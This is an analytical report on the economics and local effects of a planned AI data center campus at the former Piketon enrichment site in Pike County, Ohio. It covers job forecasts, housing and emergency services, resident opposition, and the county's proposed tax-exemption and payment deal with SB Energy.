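Tony Montgomery, a county commissioner, said the area had not seen a major employer since 2001, according to WOUB's *Could data centers boost Appalachian Ohio?* Taken literally, that is wrong, because more people work at the site now than when USEC decided to close the plant. But the cleanup is temporary, and Montgomery presumably meant an employer that intends to stay.

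### What the forecasts count

Public forecasts of the construction workforce more than tripled between March and August 2026. DOE gave the first figures. *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2026) reports that Abhijeet Sathe, SB Energy's co-chief executive, gave much higher ones at a manufacturers' conference. Later figures appear in a J News Network article from 2026, *Leaders talk jobs, investment as PORTS campus takes shape in Pike County*, and in *Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026), an account of a county meeting.

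| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Construction | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | DOE fact sheet | More than 10,000 over four years | "Thousands" |
| March 24 | DOE | 10,000 | More than 2,000 |
| April 21 | The advisory board | 30,000 or more | No figure |
| August 17 | OpenAI | 35,000 over six years | 2,500 |
| August 27 | Abhijeet Sathe, SB Energy | 35,000 | 2,500 |
| October 14 | Federal projections cited for a meeting of local leaders | Up to 30,000 at the peak | More than 1,000 |
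| November 24 | John Oberle, the county's lawyer | 25,000 to 30,000 | No figure |

The longer schedule may explain part of the increase. A wider definition of the project does not, because the U.S. Department of Energy had already included the power plant, gas pipeline, transmission lines and substations in its March figure.

The forecasts may also count different things. OpenAI expects the project to "create 35,000 construction jobs" by 2032, which could mean the number of people at work in the busiest month or everyone hired over six years. The total hired can be much larger than the number at work in any month. By 1954, about half the people hired to build the diffusion plant had left. The county has to plan for that monthly peak because it determines how many beds, parking spaces and ambulances are needed.

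Adding the permanent jobs to the construction jobs gives 37,500, but that many people would never be at work on the same day. Most construction workers leave when their part of the building is finished, while an operating job can support a mortgage for decades. A big construction figure is mainly a measure of how much strain the county can expect, and the operating figure shows how many jobs will remain after 2032.

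Very few of the permanent jobs would be at the power plant. A poster at a company open house in Waverly that summer listed about 5,000 skilled trades workers and 400 planning and construction staff to build the plant, but only 110 people to run it. If the project creates 2,500 permanent jobs in total, each of the 17 data center buildings would have about 140. Ohio's nearly 200 existing data centers had about 17,300 permanent employees in 2024, or just under 90 each, by the state Chamber of Commerce's count. The Piketon buildings would be unusually large, so 140 is believable. The October projection would leave only about 50 per building. Nobody has publicly explained why that projection is less than half the companies' figure. Until someone does, the county would be wise to treat 2,500 as the upper end of a range.

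### When the cleanup jobs end

DOE expects demolition and the related soil and groundwater work to take up to 15 more years. Most of the cleanup jobs will then disappear, so many of the jobs the campus adds would replace work the county is going to lose. The companies forecast 2,500 operating jobs, slightly more than the site's present workforce, but under the October projection the campus would replace less than half of that workforce. The 300 operating jobs Centrus plans would help, as would any at Oklo's reactors.

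The last data center should open in 2032, several years before demolition ends, so demolition workers could move to the data centers gradually instead of all looking for jobs at once.

Some cleanup workers would need little retraining to work at a data center. Data centers and the cleanup both employ electricians, cooling mechanics, security guards and safety staff. Radiation technicians and people who know how to handle uranium are a better match for Centrus or Oklo. SODI lists the nuclear-trained workforce among the site's selling points.

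Shawnee State University, in the city of Portsmouth, has partnered with five career and technical centers to prepare high school students and adults for technical work (J News Network's *Pickaway-Ross CTC joins Shawnee State’s new ShawneeWORKS career pathway partnership*, 2026). The state awarded $495,000 toward a recruitment center in Piketon for jobs connected with the site (The Highland County Press' *ODJFS invests $495K in new Piketon Recruitment and Career Center*). It has also approved $10 million for training equipment at colleges and career centers across the region (The Highland County Press' *SSCC, southeast Ohio campuses receive a share of $10 million*). It is too early to know how many local people these programs will place in jobs at the campus.

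### What happened around other data centers

Research on other data centers gives little reason to expect a broad local boom. Mike Hicks, an economist at Ball State University in Indiana, studied employment around data centers in Texas and found no significant effect on local labor markets, even in construction or data center management. The centers tended to hire people away from nearby telecommunications companies. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology did find economic benefits, but mostly in metropolitan areas, with "negligible gains" in rural counties, according to the Athens County Independent.

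Industry reports use a different method and give much higher totals. The Ohio chamber said data centers supported 92,217 jobs in 2024, more than five times the number of permanent employees. The rest were construction jobs and jobs that a statistical model attributed to the industry's spending. Hicks considers such models unreliable because they cannot distinguish new jobs from ones that moved.

Union records look more encouraging. Local 1105 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers grew from about 450 members in 2020 to more than 3,000 now. Its business development liaison, Ashley Labaki, attributes the growth to data centers in Licking County, east of Columbus. The increase does not necessarily contradict Hicks, since a union can grow by signing up electricians who previously worked elsewhere.

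Bobby Cole, the business manager for pipefitters in neighboring Scioto County, said 65 of his members were traveling to Columbus, nearly all to build data centers. They earned an average of more than $204,000 each in 2024, the Scioto County Daily News reported. A campus at Piketon would let them do the same work closer to home.

Hicks cautioned that a project as large as Pike County's might have different effects from the ones he had studied. He also said that a lack of new jobs was a reason not to subsidize data centers, but not a reason to keep them out, because they can bring in a lot of tax revenue. The payments to Pike County may matter more than the jobs.

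The campus would also take up land that could have other uses. Rick Platt, who runs a port authority in Licking County, compared an industrial park that has 2,000 workers with a site 15 miles away that has the same acreage and average pay but only 70 workers. His comparison applies less to DOE's land at Piketon, because SODI spent years looking for employers who wanted it, and more to the private farmland, which is already in use.

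### Room for 30,000 workers

Pike County had 14,607 residents in 1950, and the 22,500 construction workers at the 1954 peak outnumbered them by about half. Thirty thousand workers today would outnumber residents by about a tenth. The new boom would be smaller relative to the population, but it could last six years instead of four.

About two-thirds of the diffusion plant's builders came from outside the area. If the same share held for a workforce of 30,000, some 20,000 people would need somewhere to stay, in a county with about 12,000 homes, most of them occupied. Better roads should let more of them commute from Chillicothe, Portsmouth or even Columbus. But other large projects in the region will need the same electricians and pipefitters. By June 2026 developers had proposed at least nine data centers in southeast Ohio, Forster reported, and Centrus expects to need 1,000 construction workers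 of its own.

Rents would probably rise first. A pipefitter earning $204,000 a year can outbid almost any local tenant, so landlords would gain while residents on ordinary wages paid more or moved away. Building thousands of permanent homes would ease the shortage but could leave the county with empty ones, as happened in 1955. Trailers and temporary camps avoid that problem, but they still need water, sewers and police, which the county has to arrange before the workers arrive.

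If every two cars carried three workers, 30,000 workers would bring about 20,000 cars a day to roads that also have to carry turbines and concrete. Staggered shifts or buses from distant parking lots would ease congestion.

Emergency services are harder to plan for. The old plant has its own firefighters, medical crews and guards, as well as mutual aid agreements with local first responders. But most of the campus would be on private land outside the federal site, where local departments would normally respond. "One fire truck costs a million dollars," said Audrey Dotson, who lives near a planned Google data center in Scioto County.

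Workers who leave their families at home would add few pupils to local schools, but those who settle for several years may bring children. Clinics would see more patients in either case.

In the 1950s the federal government paid for some of the new schools and sewers because it owned the plant. A private company is building the AI campus, and Jud Lilly, DOE's acting site lead, told the advisory board in April that it is "a non-governmental project." Pike County is instead seeking commitments on roads, water and sewer lines, and emergency response in its talks with SB Energy, according to Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026).

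### Recommendation 26-01

The residents who advise DOE on the cleanup tried to get federal help with these problems a month after the campus announcement. In the Portsmouth Site Specific Advisory Board's *Recommendation 26-01* (2026), adopted on April 21, they welcomed the project but wrote that nobody could have anticipated its "sheer magnitude." They asked DOE to:

- pay for fast regional planning across Pike, Scioto, Ross and Jackson counties, with Ohio University helping to lead it
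- support better roads outside the site for 30,000 or more construction workers
- help prepare housing, health care, schools, policing and food supply
- coordinate economic planning among federal, state and local bodies
- help train local people for both construction and operating jobs
- expand environmental monitoring and assess the cumulative effects of cleanup and new industry

Two members thought the draft was not specific enough. Angel Glass said growth was coming quickly and the wording was "still somewhat vague." She asked whether any formal planning group existed. DOE's coordinator, Greg Simonton, did not know of one, although the board's chair, Donna Carson, said SODI had started meeting weekly with county commissioners and Ohio University. Chandler Grooms asked whether the board should request a specific sum. The meeting's facilitator, a DOE contractor, explained that the board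 usually avoided this because members might argue about the number instead of the need. The recommendation passed without an amount.

Simonton (2026) replied for DOE on May 28. He accepted the recommendation but warned that limits on funding from Congress and federal procurement law restrict DOE's budget. In his short letter, he set no budget or deadline and did not address the six requests individually.

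The reply gives the four counties very little to plan with. Simonton had already told the board that DOE would help the area prepare but would not pay directly for things like housing, so nobody should have expected a building program. But DOE could have offered to pay for a traffic study or a housing survey, which would cost little compared with the cleanup budget. By leaving out an amount, the board also made it easier for DOE to agree without committing money.

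### Support for the project

Montgomery called the campus "a game changer for us" in the spring. He also acknowledged that some residents would not believe in it until something happened. At the Waverly open house, he said the county had asked what would happen to the buildings if the project stopped being viable in five or ten years, and was trying to address that. He still thought the jobs and investment outweighed the risks.

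State and federal politicians have been less guarded. SB Energy has collected their endorsements. In one, US Senator Bernie Moreno wrote that southeast Ohio was getting a development on the site "after 40 years of promises."

SODI has the most direct interest because its purpose is to find new uses for the site. The Center Square's *Little talk of ‘world’s largest’ data center planned for southern Ohio* reports that SODI's director, Steve Shepherd, declined to comment on the plans. In April, however, SODI's Kevin Shoemaker presented AI data centers combined with power generation to the advisory board as part of the site's future.

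Building trades unions support the work but want it to go to local people. David Bland, of a regional painters' union, has seen developers promise to hire locally and then bring in crews from elsewhere. "If we can't build it and we can't maintain it with our local people," he said, "then we don't really need it."

The project has a memorandum of understanding with North America's Building Trades Unions. OpenAI says it and SB Energy will work to give priority to local workers and suppliers, but it has not announced a minimum share for them. OpenAI has promised a yearly public report on local hiring, which would be most useful if it gave workers' home counties by trade. A simpler breakdown from 1954 showed that newcomers held nearly all the pipe fitting and plumbing jobs at the diffusion plant.

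### Letters from land buyers

At an open house on August 27, residents crowded around an aerial map of the power plant site because it showed their houses, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Landowners Take Note* (2026). The campus raises questions for people living there, including whether to sell and what staying would be like if their neighbors sold.

Dennis and Deborah Hopkins would see the power plant from their front windows. A company connected with the project offered to buy their property, but they refused. "I want to keep my house," Deborah Hopkins said. "I want my land."

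Landowners whose property SB Energy wants for its data centers are in a stronger position than the farmers of 1952, whose land the government condemned, because the company needs willing sellers. Owners along the new power line and pipeline may have less choice, because utilities can often obtain a right of way through the courts.

Refusing to sell does not stop a project, though. Fortune (2026) described a Kentucky family who turned down $26 million for their farm. The developer bought from other owners instead, and the planning commission approved rezoning for more than 2,000 acres. The data center, if built, would stand next to the family's farm.

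In West Virginia, the developer Nscale has taken a more open approach. Ross reports in *Time to sell?* that it set up a purchase program for all 53 houses in a subdivision bordering its campus, and that some owners are selling. A program like that lets neighbors know who is eligible and decide with the same information, whereas households that receive offers by private letter have to guess what the others have heard.

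Gina Doyle, of Don't Dump On Us, argued in a written statement to the advisory board in April that buyouts change a whole community, including the people who stay, and that many residents felt the conversations were "happening around them, not with them." The dates support her. SB Energy was surveying private parcels in late 2025, and DOE cleared its lease that November, but the public did not hear about a data center on the site until 2026.

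### How opposition became visible

More than 100 people came to the first open house in Waverly, and Inside Climate News found no sign of an organized campaign against the project. Doyle, who lives about three miles away, said there were almost no outspoken opponents in her community. She attributed this to loyalty, since nearly everyone had worked at the plant or had a friend or relative who did. Terri Slater, from neighboring Jackson County, thought the area was so poor that it would accept projects others would refuse.

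A local opposition group had formed by September, and its founder gave an interview for Buckeye Country 105.5's *Appalachians Against Data Centers* (2026). On November 24 about 100 people filled the county's meeting room in Waverly to comment on the county's draft terms with SB Energy. They spoke about cancer in their families, contaminated land, letters from buyers, water and noise. Buckeye Country 105.5 reported that the meeting ended at about 8:15 p.m., less than two hours after it began, but Salley, who reviewed a full recording by the longtime activist Vina Colley, wrote that residents talked for more than three and a half hours.

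People with complaints are more likely to attend a meeting like this, so it does not measure public opinion as a poll would. It does show that people's quiet over the summer did not mean they consented.

Oberle told the audience that "nothing has been decided." He said the county had already sent more than 28,000 postcards and that there had been 25 open houses. That is more postcards than the county has residents, so some must have been repeat mailings or gone to addresses elsewhere. But the commissioners had approved the nonbinding terms on November 18, six days before they heard the comments. The draft gave people something definite to discuss, but a hearing before the vote would have been more convincing to residents who already felt left out.

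Don't Dump On Us wants an independent health study, plain-language information, outside checks on monitoring and a say before decisions are made. Only the study depends on difficult science, so DOE, the county and SB Energy could provide much of the rest now by publishing the lease, maps of planned land purchases and monitoring results as they arrive.

### Concerns old and new

Some of the objections would come up at any data center of this size. Others come from the site's history.

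| Subject | At any large data center | At Piketon in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Some cooling systems use a great deal | Four polluted plumes lie under the old plant |
| Air | Exhaust from backup generators | Dust from demolition and from digging in contaminated soil |
| Land | Loss of farmland and rural views | Memory of the farms the government took in 1952 |
| Health | Noise and air pollution | Decades of worry about radiation and cancer |
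| Notice | Private negotiations with developers | A 2017 neptunium reading that took a year and a half to reach the public |

The history also weakens some objections. As Forster noted, the site already held a huge industrial plant that used a lot of power and water, so a large complex there is less of a change than it would be in open country. OpenAI expects the data centers to use about as much water day to day as an office building with the same number of people. It says the project is working with DOE to use the site's existing water system.

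This argument applies much better to the federal land than to the farms next to it, where most of the campus would go. The advisory board's request to study the cumulative effects matters because cleanup of the old plant will continue throughout construction, so people there would live near two industrial sites at once.

### Efforts to limit data centers

In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area and 27 percent were in favor, according to the County Commissioners Association of Ohio. Opinion in Pike County may well differ, because the county needs jobs and has long experience with heavy industry.

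The association also noted that OpenAI had reported a suspected Chinese influence operation that used AI-generated posts to stir up opposition. It warned against concluding that most of the opposition was foreign; there was no independent evidence that it was. Opponents in Ohio have included tourism guides and lawyers who spoke at public hearings under their own names.

Ten Ohio communities were due to vote on data center moratoria in November 2026, according to Gearino (2026). The city council in Ironton, about 25 miles southeast of Portsmouth, proposed one earlier that year (WOUB, 2026). Commissioners in the surrounding county said they had no authority to stop development on private property. Local governments usually do that through zoning, which many rural communities in southeast Ohio lack (WOUB, 2026).

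A local government's refusal may not stop a data center. Saline Township, Michigan, voted down a data center for OpenAI and Oracle, but the developer sued and the township settled, allowing the project to proceed. At Piketon, local rules would probably have even less effect on the 189 acres that DOE owns.

A statewide ban would be a more serious obstacle. The group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban the largest data centers, and the measure could reach voters in 2027. SB Energy plans to start building its first phase before the end of 2026, but most of the 17 buildings would come later. If the amendment passed, those later buildings could depend on whether it exempted projects already under way.

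## The money offered to local government

Pike County has little power to stop the campus, so it has concentrated on what it can get in return. On November 18, 2026, the county commissioners approved a term sheet outlining a deal worth about $3 billion to $4 billion to local bodies over many years. The term sheet is a proposal published for comment, and no signed agreement had been reported by early December.

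### Seventy years of untaxed land

State and local governments cannot tax federal property. The farms came off the tax rolls when the Atomic Energy Commission took them over in 1952, and the $750 million plant was never added.

The Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy (DOE) pay communities in place of lost taxes. According to GAO's *Payments in Lieu of Taxes* (2019), DOE decides whether and how much to pay, but the payment generally cannot exceed the tax on the land in its condition when the government acquired it. Pike County could therefore ask for the tax on farmland, but not on the enrichment plant, one of the largest industrial plants in the country.

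From fiscal 1994 to 2017, communities around the Portsmouth site received $590,542 in total, while those around Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State, received $115 million. GAO attributes most of the Portsmouth money to neighboring Scioto County and only $129,409 to Pike County, which is odd because the site is in Pike County.

Hanford has far more land, and DOE had agreed to treat much of its rangeland as irrigated farmland, which is more valuable. Pike County also lost time by not billing DOE regularly. In February 2018 it sent a single invoice covering five years and asked for higher payments.

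By 2022 Pike County was getting $47,000 a year. Tim Ryan, an Ohio Democrat on the House subcommittee that funds DOE, told the House that this was "paltry" (Ryan 2022, *Pike County Deserves a Larger PILT Payment*). The payment came to about $13 an acre, compared with about $54 at Hanford in 2017, so it was low even for the size of the site.

The schools have received one much larger sum, $20 million from Congress to replace Zahn's Corner Middle School, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Middle school replacement funds included in Portsmouth 2023 budget* (2023). The money did not give the district a regular income. Local officials broke ground on the new building in August 2024, Sherrod Brown's office (2024) announced.

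Forster reported in June that SB Energy would owe no property tax on the 189 acres it leases from DOE, but private land is taxable unless a local government grants an exemption. He asked SB Energy whether it would seek one and received no answer before he published. The November term sheet proposes a complete exemption for 15 years.

### What the commissioners approved

The county's lawyer told residents that talks with the company began in July. The negotiators finished the term sheet at 1:30 a.m. on the day of the vote. The presiding commissioner said the board had seen parts of it before but never the whole (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). At the same meeting, the county's lawyer said there would be no money "until we sign the definitive agreement."

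Pike County says the terms were "proposed by Pike County officials", so they do not show everything that SB Energy has accepted. On November 29, Buckeye Country 105.5 still called them a first draft and said refinements and more figures would follow.

The main part of the offer is a payment in lieu of taxes, or PILOT, a negotiated sum that a company pays local bodies in exchange for a property tax exemption. PILOTs are already used in southern Ohio. The Highland County Press reported that neighboring Highland County collected $2.25 million from solar farms this year for its general fund, schools, townships and fire districts, among others.

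SB Energy, its affiliates or the campus's later owners and operators would make all the payments.

| Component | Value with 17 buildings | What triggers payment | What the public gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT | $1.5 billion | Signing, three fixed dates, then each operating building | Real property tax on each building for 15 years |
| Upfront capital | $300 million | Construction financing for buildings 1, 3 and 5 | Sales tax on construction materials |
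| Local sales tax guarantee | $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion, unsettled | Each operating building, for 15 years | Some of the county sales tax on equipment, if the state grants an exemption |
| Annual payments to a new foundation | Not agreed | Not agreed | Not agreed |
| Project coordination fund | Up to $6 million | Signing, then a low balance | Nothing |

These add up to between $3.3 billion and $4.1 billion. The sales tax guarantee makes up about half of that, and the two sides have not settled its conditions.

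The coordination fund is for documented costs that local bodies would not have had without the project. It starts with $2 million, due within 30 days of signing, and SB Energy would top it up twice, by up to $2 million each time. A fire truck costs $1 million, so the fund would pay for little if the county had to expand its emergency services.

### How the PILOT works

SB Energy would pay the first $120 million whether or not any building was operating:

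- $10 million within five business days of signing
- $40 million on September 1, 2027
- $50 million on September 1, 2028
- $20 million on September 1, 2029

After that, it would pay $5,411,764.71 a year for each operating building for 15 years. With 17 buildings, that would be $92 million a year, or $1.38 billion over that period. The early payments would bring the total to $1.5 billion.

That total is exactly $100 million a year for 15 years, so the $120 million appears to be an advance. Without the advance, an even split would be about $5.88 million per building each year. The advance helps the county because construction workers will need roads and police long before the first building opens.

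SB Energy's lease agreements divide the campus into groups of nine and eight buildings, so nine is a natural stopping point for the project. If it stopped there, the annual payments would total $730.6 million over 15 years. With the advance, the county and the other recipients would get $850.6 million, or 57 percent of the advertised amount.

Seven bodies would share the money according to current property tax rates: the county, Scioto and Union townships, the Scioto Valley and Eastern school districts, the county's career and technical center, and a regional board for addiction and mental health services. School taxes are usually the largest part of an Ohio property tax bill, so the two districts would probably receive most of the money.

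School boards may also have to approve the tax exemption, because the program that Ohio counties commonly use for new buildings normally requires their consent for exemptions of more than 75 percent.

The payment is the same for every building, wherever it stands. If about three of the 17 buildings went up on the leased federal land, they would bring in $16 million a year from land that has yielded almost nothing since 1952. On the private land, the county would give up a tax it could otherwise collect.

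### What the property tax might have been

Ohio taxes real property on 35 percent of its market value. A local rate of 5 percent on that share is a reasonable assumption for business property in rural Ohio, though it is not Pike County's actual rate. At that rate, the yearly tax would be 1.75 percent of market value.

The buildings' value is harder to estimate because SB Energy has not published a budget. The industry often estimates the cost of large data centers at about $10 million a megawatt, excluding computers. At that rate, a building of 472 megawatts, the average for the campus, would cost about $4.7 billion.

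Much of that cost would not be subject to property tax even without an exemption. Ohio no longer taxes most business equipment, including the computers and possibly much of the cooling and electrical machinery. The tax owed would depend on how much of the cost the county auditor could treat as real property.

| Share of construction cost taxed as real property | Ordinary tax per building each year | PILOT, with the advance, as a share of that tax |
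|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $8.3 million | 71 percent |
| 25 percent | $20.7 million | 28 percent |
| 50 percent | $41.3 million | 14 percent |

The payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT) would match the ordinary tax only if the auditor valued each building at about $336 million, or 7 percent of its assumed cost. In the middle case, taxing 17 buildings in full would raise about $5.3 billion over 15 years, more than three times as much as the PILOT.

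These figures probably overstate the loss. Buildings lose value as they age. Some Ohio levies also raise a fixed sum, so a much larger tax base would lower everyone's rate instead of bringing in more money. Ohio generally gives less aid to school districts with more taxable property, but exempt buildings don't count as taxable property, so the districts could receive the PILOT without losing aid.

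But the state education department spent only about $48.9 million in the whole county in fiscal 2025, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Pike County FY 2025*. Even if every district lost all of that aid, the loss would close only a fifth of the yearly gap in the middle case. The PILOT is very large for Pike County, at about $3,400 a year per resident, but it is still likely to be much less than the tax it replaces.

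### The upfront $300 million

SB Energy would pay $100 million when it closed construction financing for each of the first, third and fifth buildings. Each payment would reach places that get nothing from the PILOT.

| Recipient | Share of each $100 million |
|---|---|
| Pike County general fund | $49 million |
| Pike 2040 Community Foundation | $20 million |
| Waverly City Schools | $5 million |
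| Western Local Schools | $5 million |
| Village of Waverly | $5 million |
| Village of Piketon | $5 million |
| Village of Beaver | $5 million |
| Townships outside the PILOT, at $500,000 each | $6 million |

The last line implies 12 townships. The even split among the villages favors Beaver, which is much smaller than Waverly. The split is not based on where the workers will live.

None of this money is due unless a new Pike County port authority approves a full sales tax exemption for construction materials. In Ohio, a port authority is a public development body and does not need a harbor. It usually takes title to a project during construction so the builder can buy materials free of sales tax.

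Most of the lost tax would be the state's, because Ohio charges 5.75 percent and Pike County about 1.5 percent. The county would normally collect $300 million on $20 billion of materials. If materials made up half the cost of each building, purchases would reach $20 billion at the ninth building. The county would gain from this trade if construction stopped early, but lose if all 17 buildings went up. The payments would all arrive by the fifth building, so the trade is a sensible way to limit the county's risk.

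### The sales tax guarantee and the foundation

Computers are the most valuable things on the campus, and companies replace them every few years. Ohio can exempt data centers from sales tax on such equipment, including the county's share. The guarantee would require SB Energy to pay part of that share to the county even if the state granted an exemption.

The proposed payment is between $5.9 million and $8.8 million a year for each operating building, or $100 million to $150 million for all 17. With nine buildings, it would total between $794 million and $1.19 billion over 15 years. The conditions depend on the company's talks with the state.

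NVIDIA expects one generation of equipment in the first nine buildings to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. The county's 1.5 percent sales tax on that amount would be $2.25 billion to $3 billion. The guarantee would replace at most about half of that, and 15 years could easily cover three generations of equipment. However, the county does not control the state exemption, so without a guarantee it could lose the tax and get nothing in return.

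At least 20 percent of the guaranteed payments would go to the Pike 2040 Community Foundation, a new body created to receive project money. With 17 buildings, that would be $300 million to $450 million, on top of $60 million from the upfront payments. SB Energy might also make annual payments to the foundation for up to 15 years, but the term sheet says these are "for discussion purposes only".

A foundation could save money for the years after construction, which a county government under pressure to spend might not do. But voters who can remove county commissioners may not be able to remove a foundation's board. The final agreement should therefore specify who appoints the board and require the board to publish its grants.

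Separately, SB Energy and OpenAI have each promised $40 million for community projects. This $80 million should not be added to the package until the agreement makes clear that it is extra.

### Inflation, stopped construction and a departing tenant

The annual PILOT payments never rise. If prices went up by 3 percent a year, the fifteenth payment would buy about two-thirds as much as the first. The county and schools would have to pay higher wages and fuel bills. With all the buildings operating, raising the payments by 3 percent a year would add about $330 million over 15 years.

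The amount the county receives also depends on how far construction gets. The next table assumes that the two sides sign the agreement on these terms, that the port authority approves its exemption, and that every finished building operates for 15 years. It leaves out the unsettled sales tax guarantee.

| Buildings completed before the project stops | PILOT | Upfront capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
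| None, with none financed | $120 million | None | $120 million |
| 1 | $201 million | $100 million | $301 million |
| 5 | $526 million | $300 million | $826 million |
| 9 | $851 million | $300 million | $1.15 billion |
| 17 | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $1.8 billion |

The terms in the first row are a useful protection because the county would be owed $120 million even if nothing were built, but it would still have to collect the money from a company whose project had just failed.

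If a tenant leaves, the county could lose its annual payment for a building that is still exempt from tax. The payment is due for each "operational building", a phrase that could exclude a finished building that stands empty. The agreement could prevent this loss by requiring payment from the day a building is finished, occupied or not, and by ending the exemption if the company stops paying.

The county also needs security for the debt. Unpaid property tax is a claim on the property, and the county can usually collect it ahead of a mortgage lender. A PILOT has that protection only if the law or the agreement provides it. Even then, the county could not seize the federal land. NVIDIA's guarantee of OpenAI's rent protects SB Energy and its lenders, so the county would need its own guarantee from a financially strong parent company, or a bank's promise to pay.

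### The case for and against the exemption

Salley reported that speakers for the county called the offer the "largest community benefit package in the country". That claim is hard to verify while half the package is unsettled. The better argument for the offer is certainty, because a fixed payment cannot shrink if the company wins an appeal over the value of its buildings. Some of the money also comes years before an ordinary tax bill would. The buildings should become taxable after 15 years, when OpenAI's 20-year leases would have about five years left.

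The offer also exceeds the tenant's earlier forecast. In August, OpenAI predicted "hundreds of millions of dollars" in state and local tax revenue over the project's lifetime, and the PILOT alone could be several times that.

Critics object to property tax abatements in general. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, argues in *Property Tax Abatements* that they are especially harmful to schools. It recommends shorter terms, job quality standards and clawbacks, which make a company repay its tax break if it doesn't meet its commitments. Opponents of abatements for data centers add that the buildings employ too few people after construction to justify the lost revenue.

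The exemption proposed at Piketon is also more generous than one under discussion nearby. In January, Scioto County was considering a 75 percent abatement for a $1 billion data center, according to the Scioto Post. The developer would still pay 25 percent of the ordinary tax, plus a PILOT starting at $500,000 a year. If a quarter of construction cost counts as real property in both places, Scioto County would get about $1.6 million a year for each $1 billion of construction, compared with about $1.2 million from the PILOT at Piketon. Piketon's upfront payments would make up most of the difference.

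An exemption makes most sense when a company would otherwise build elsewhere. By the time the commissioners voted, SB Energy had a federal lease, options on private land and a tenant for the whole campus. Moving would have been expensive, which gave the county a good bargaining position. The county has a strong case for better security and for payments that rise with inflation, even if it accepts the exemption.

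### Power plants and power lines

The tax breaks in the term sheet cover the substations and distribution lines on the campus that serve the data centers, but not the power plants or the transmission system.

This exclusion could be worth more than the PILOT. The U.S. Department of Energy put the gas plants' cost at $33.3 billion. If Ohio taxed only 7 percent of that at the same 5 percent local rate, the plants would owe about $117 million a year, compared with $92 million in annual PILOT payments from all 17 data centers. The transmission lines would add less because they cross several counties.

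But the exclusion only means that this deal would not exempt the gas plants from tax. The state could still create an exemption for them, similar to the one for renewable projects. The solar farms in Highland County pay PILOTs because a state program exempts renewable projects from the usual tax on utility equipment.

A bigger risk is that the plants' planned owner, the joint company of the US Commerce Department and a Japanese state bank, could claim the federal government's immunity from local taxes. Pike County would then again have a huge industrial plant that paid it little or nothing. The county could guard against this by making the owner agree to pay the tax, or an equal sum, whatever its legal status. Any plants built near the Gavin substation would pay their tax in Gallia County instead.
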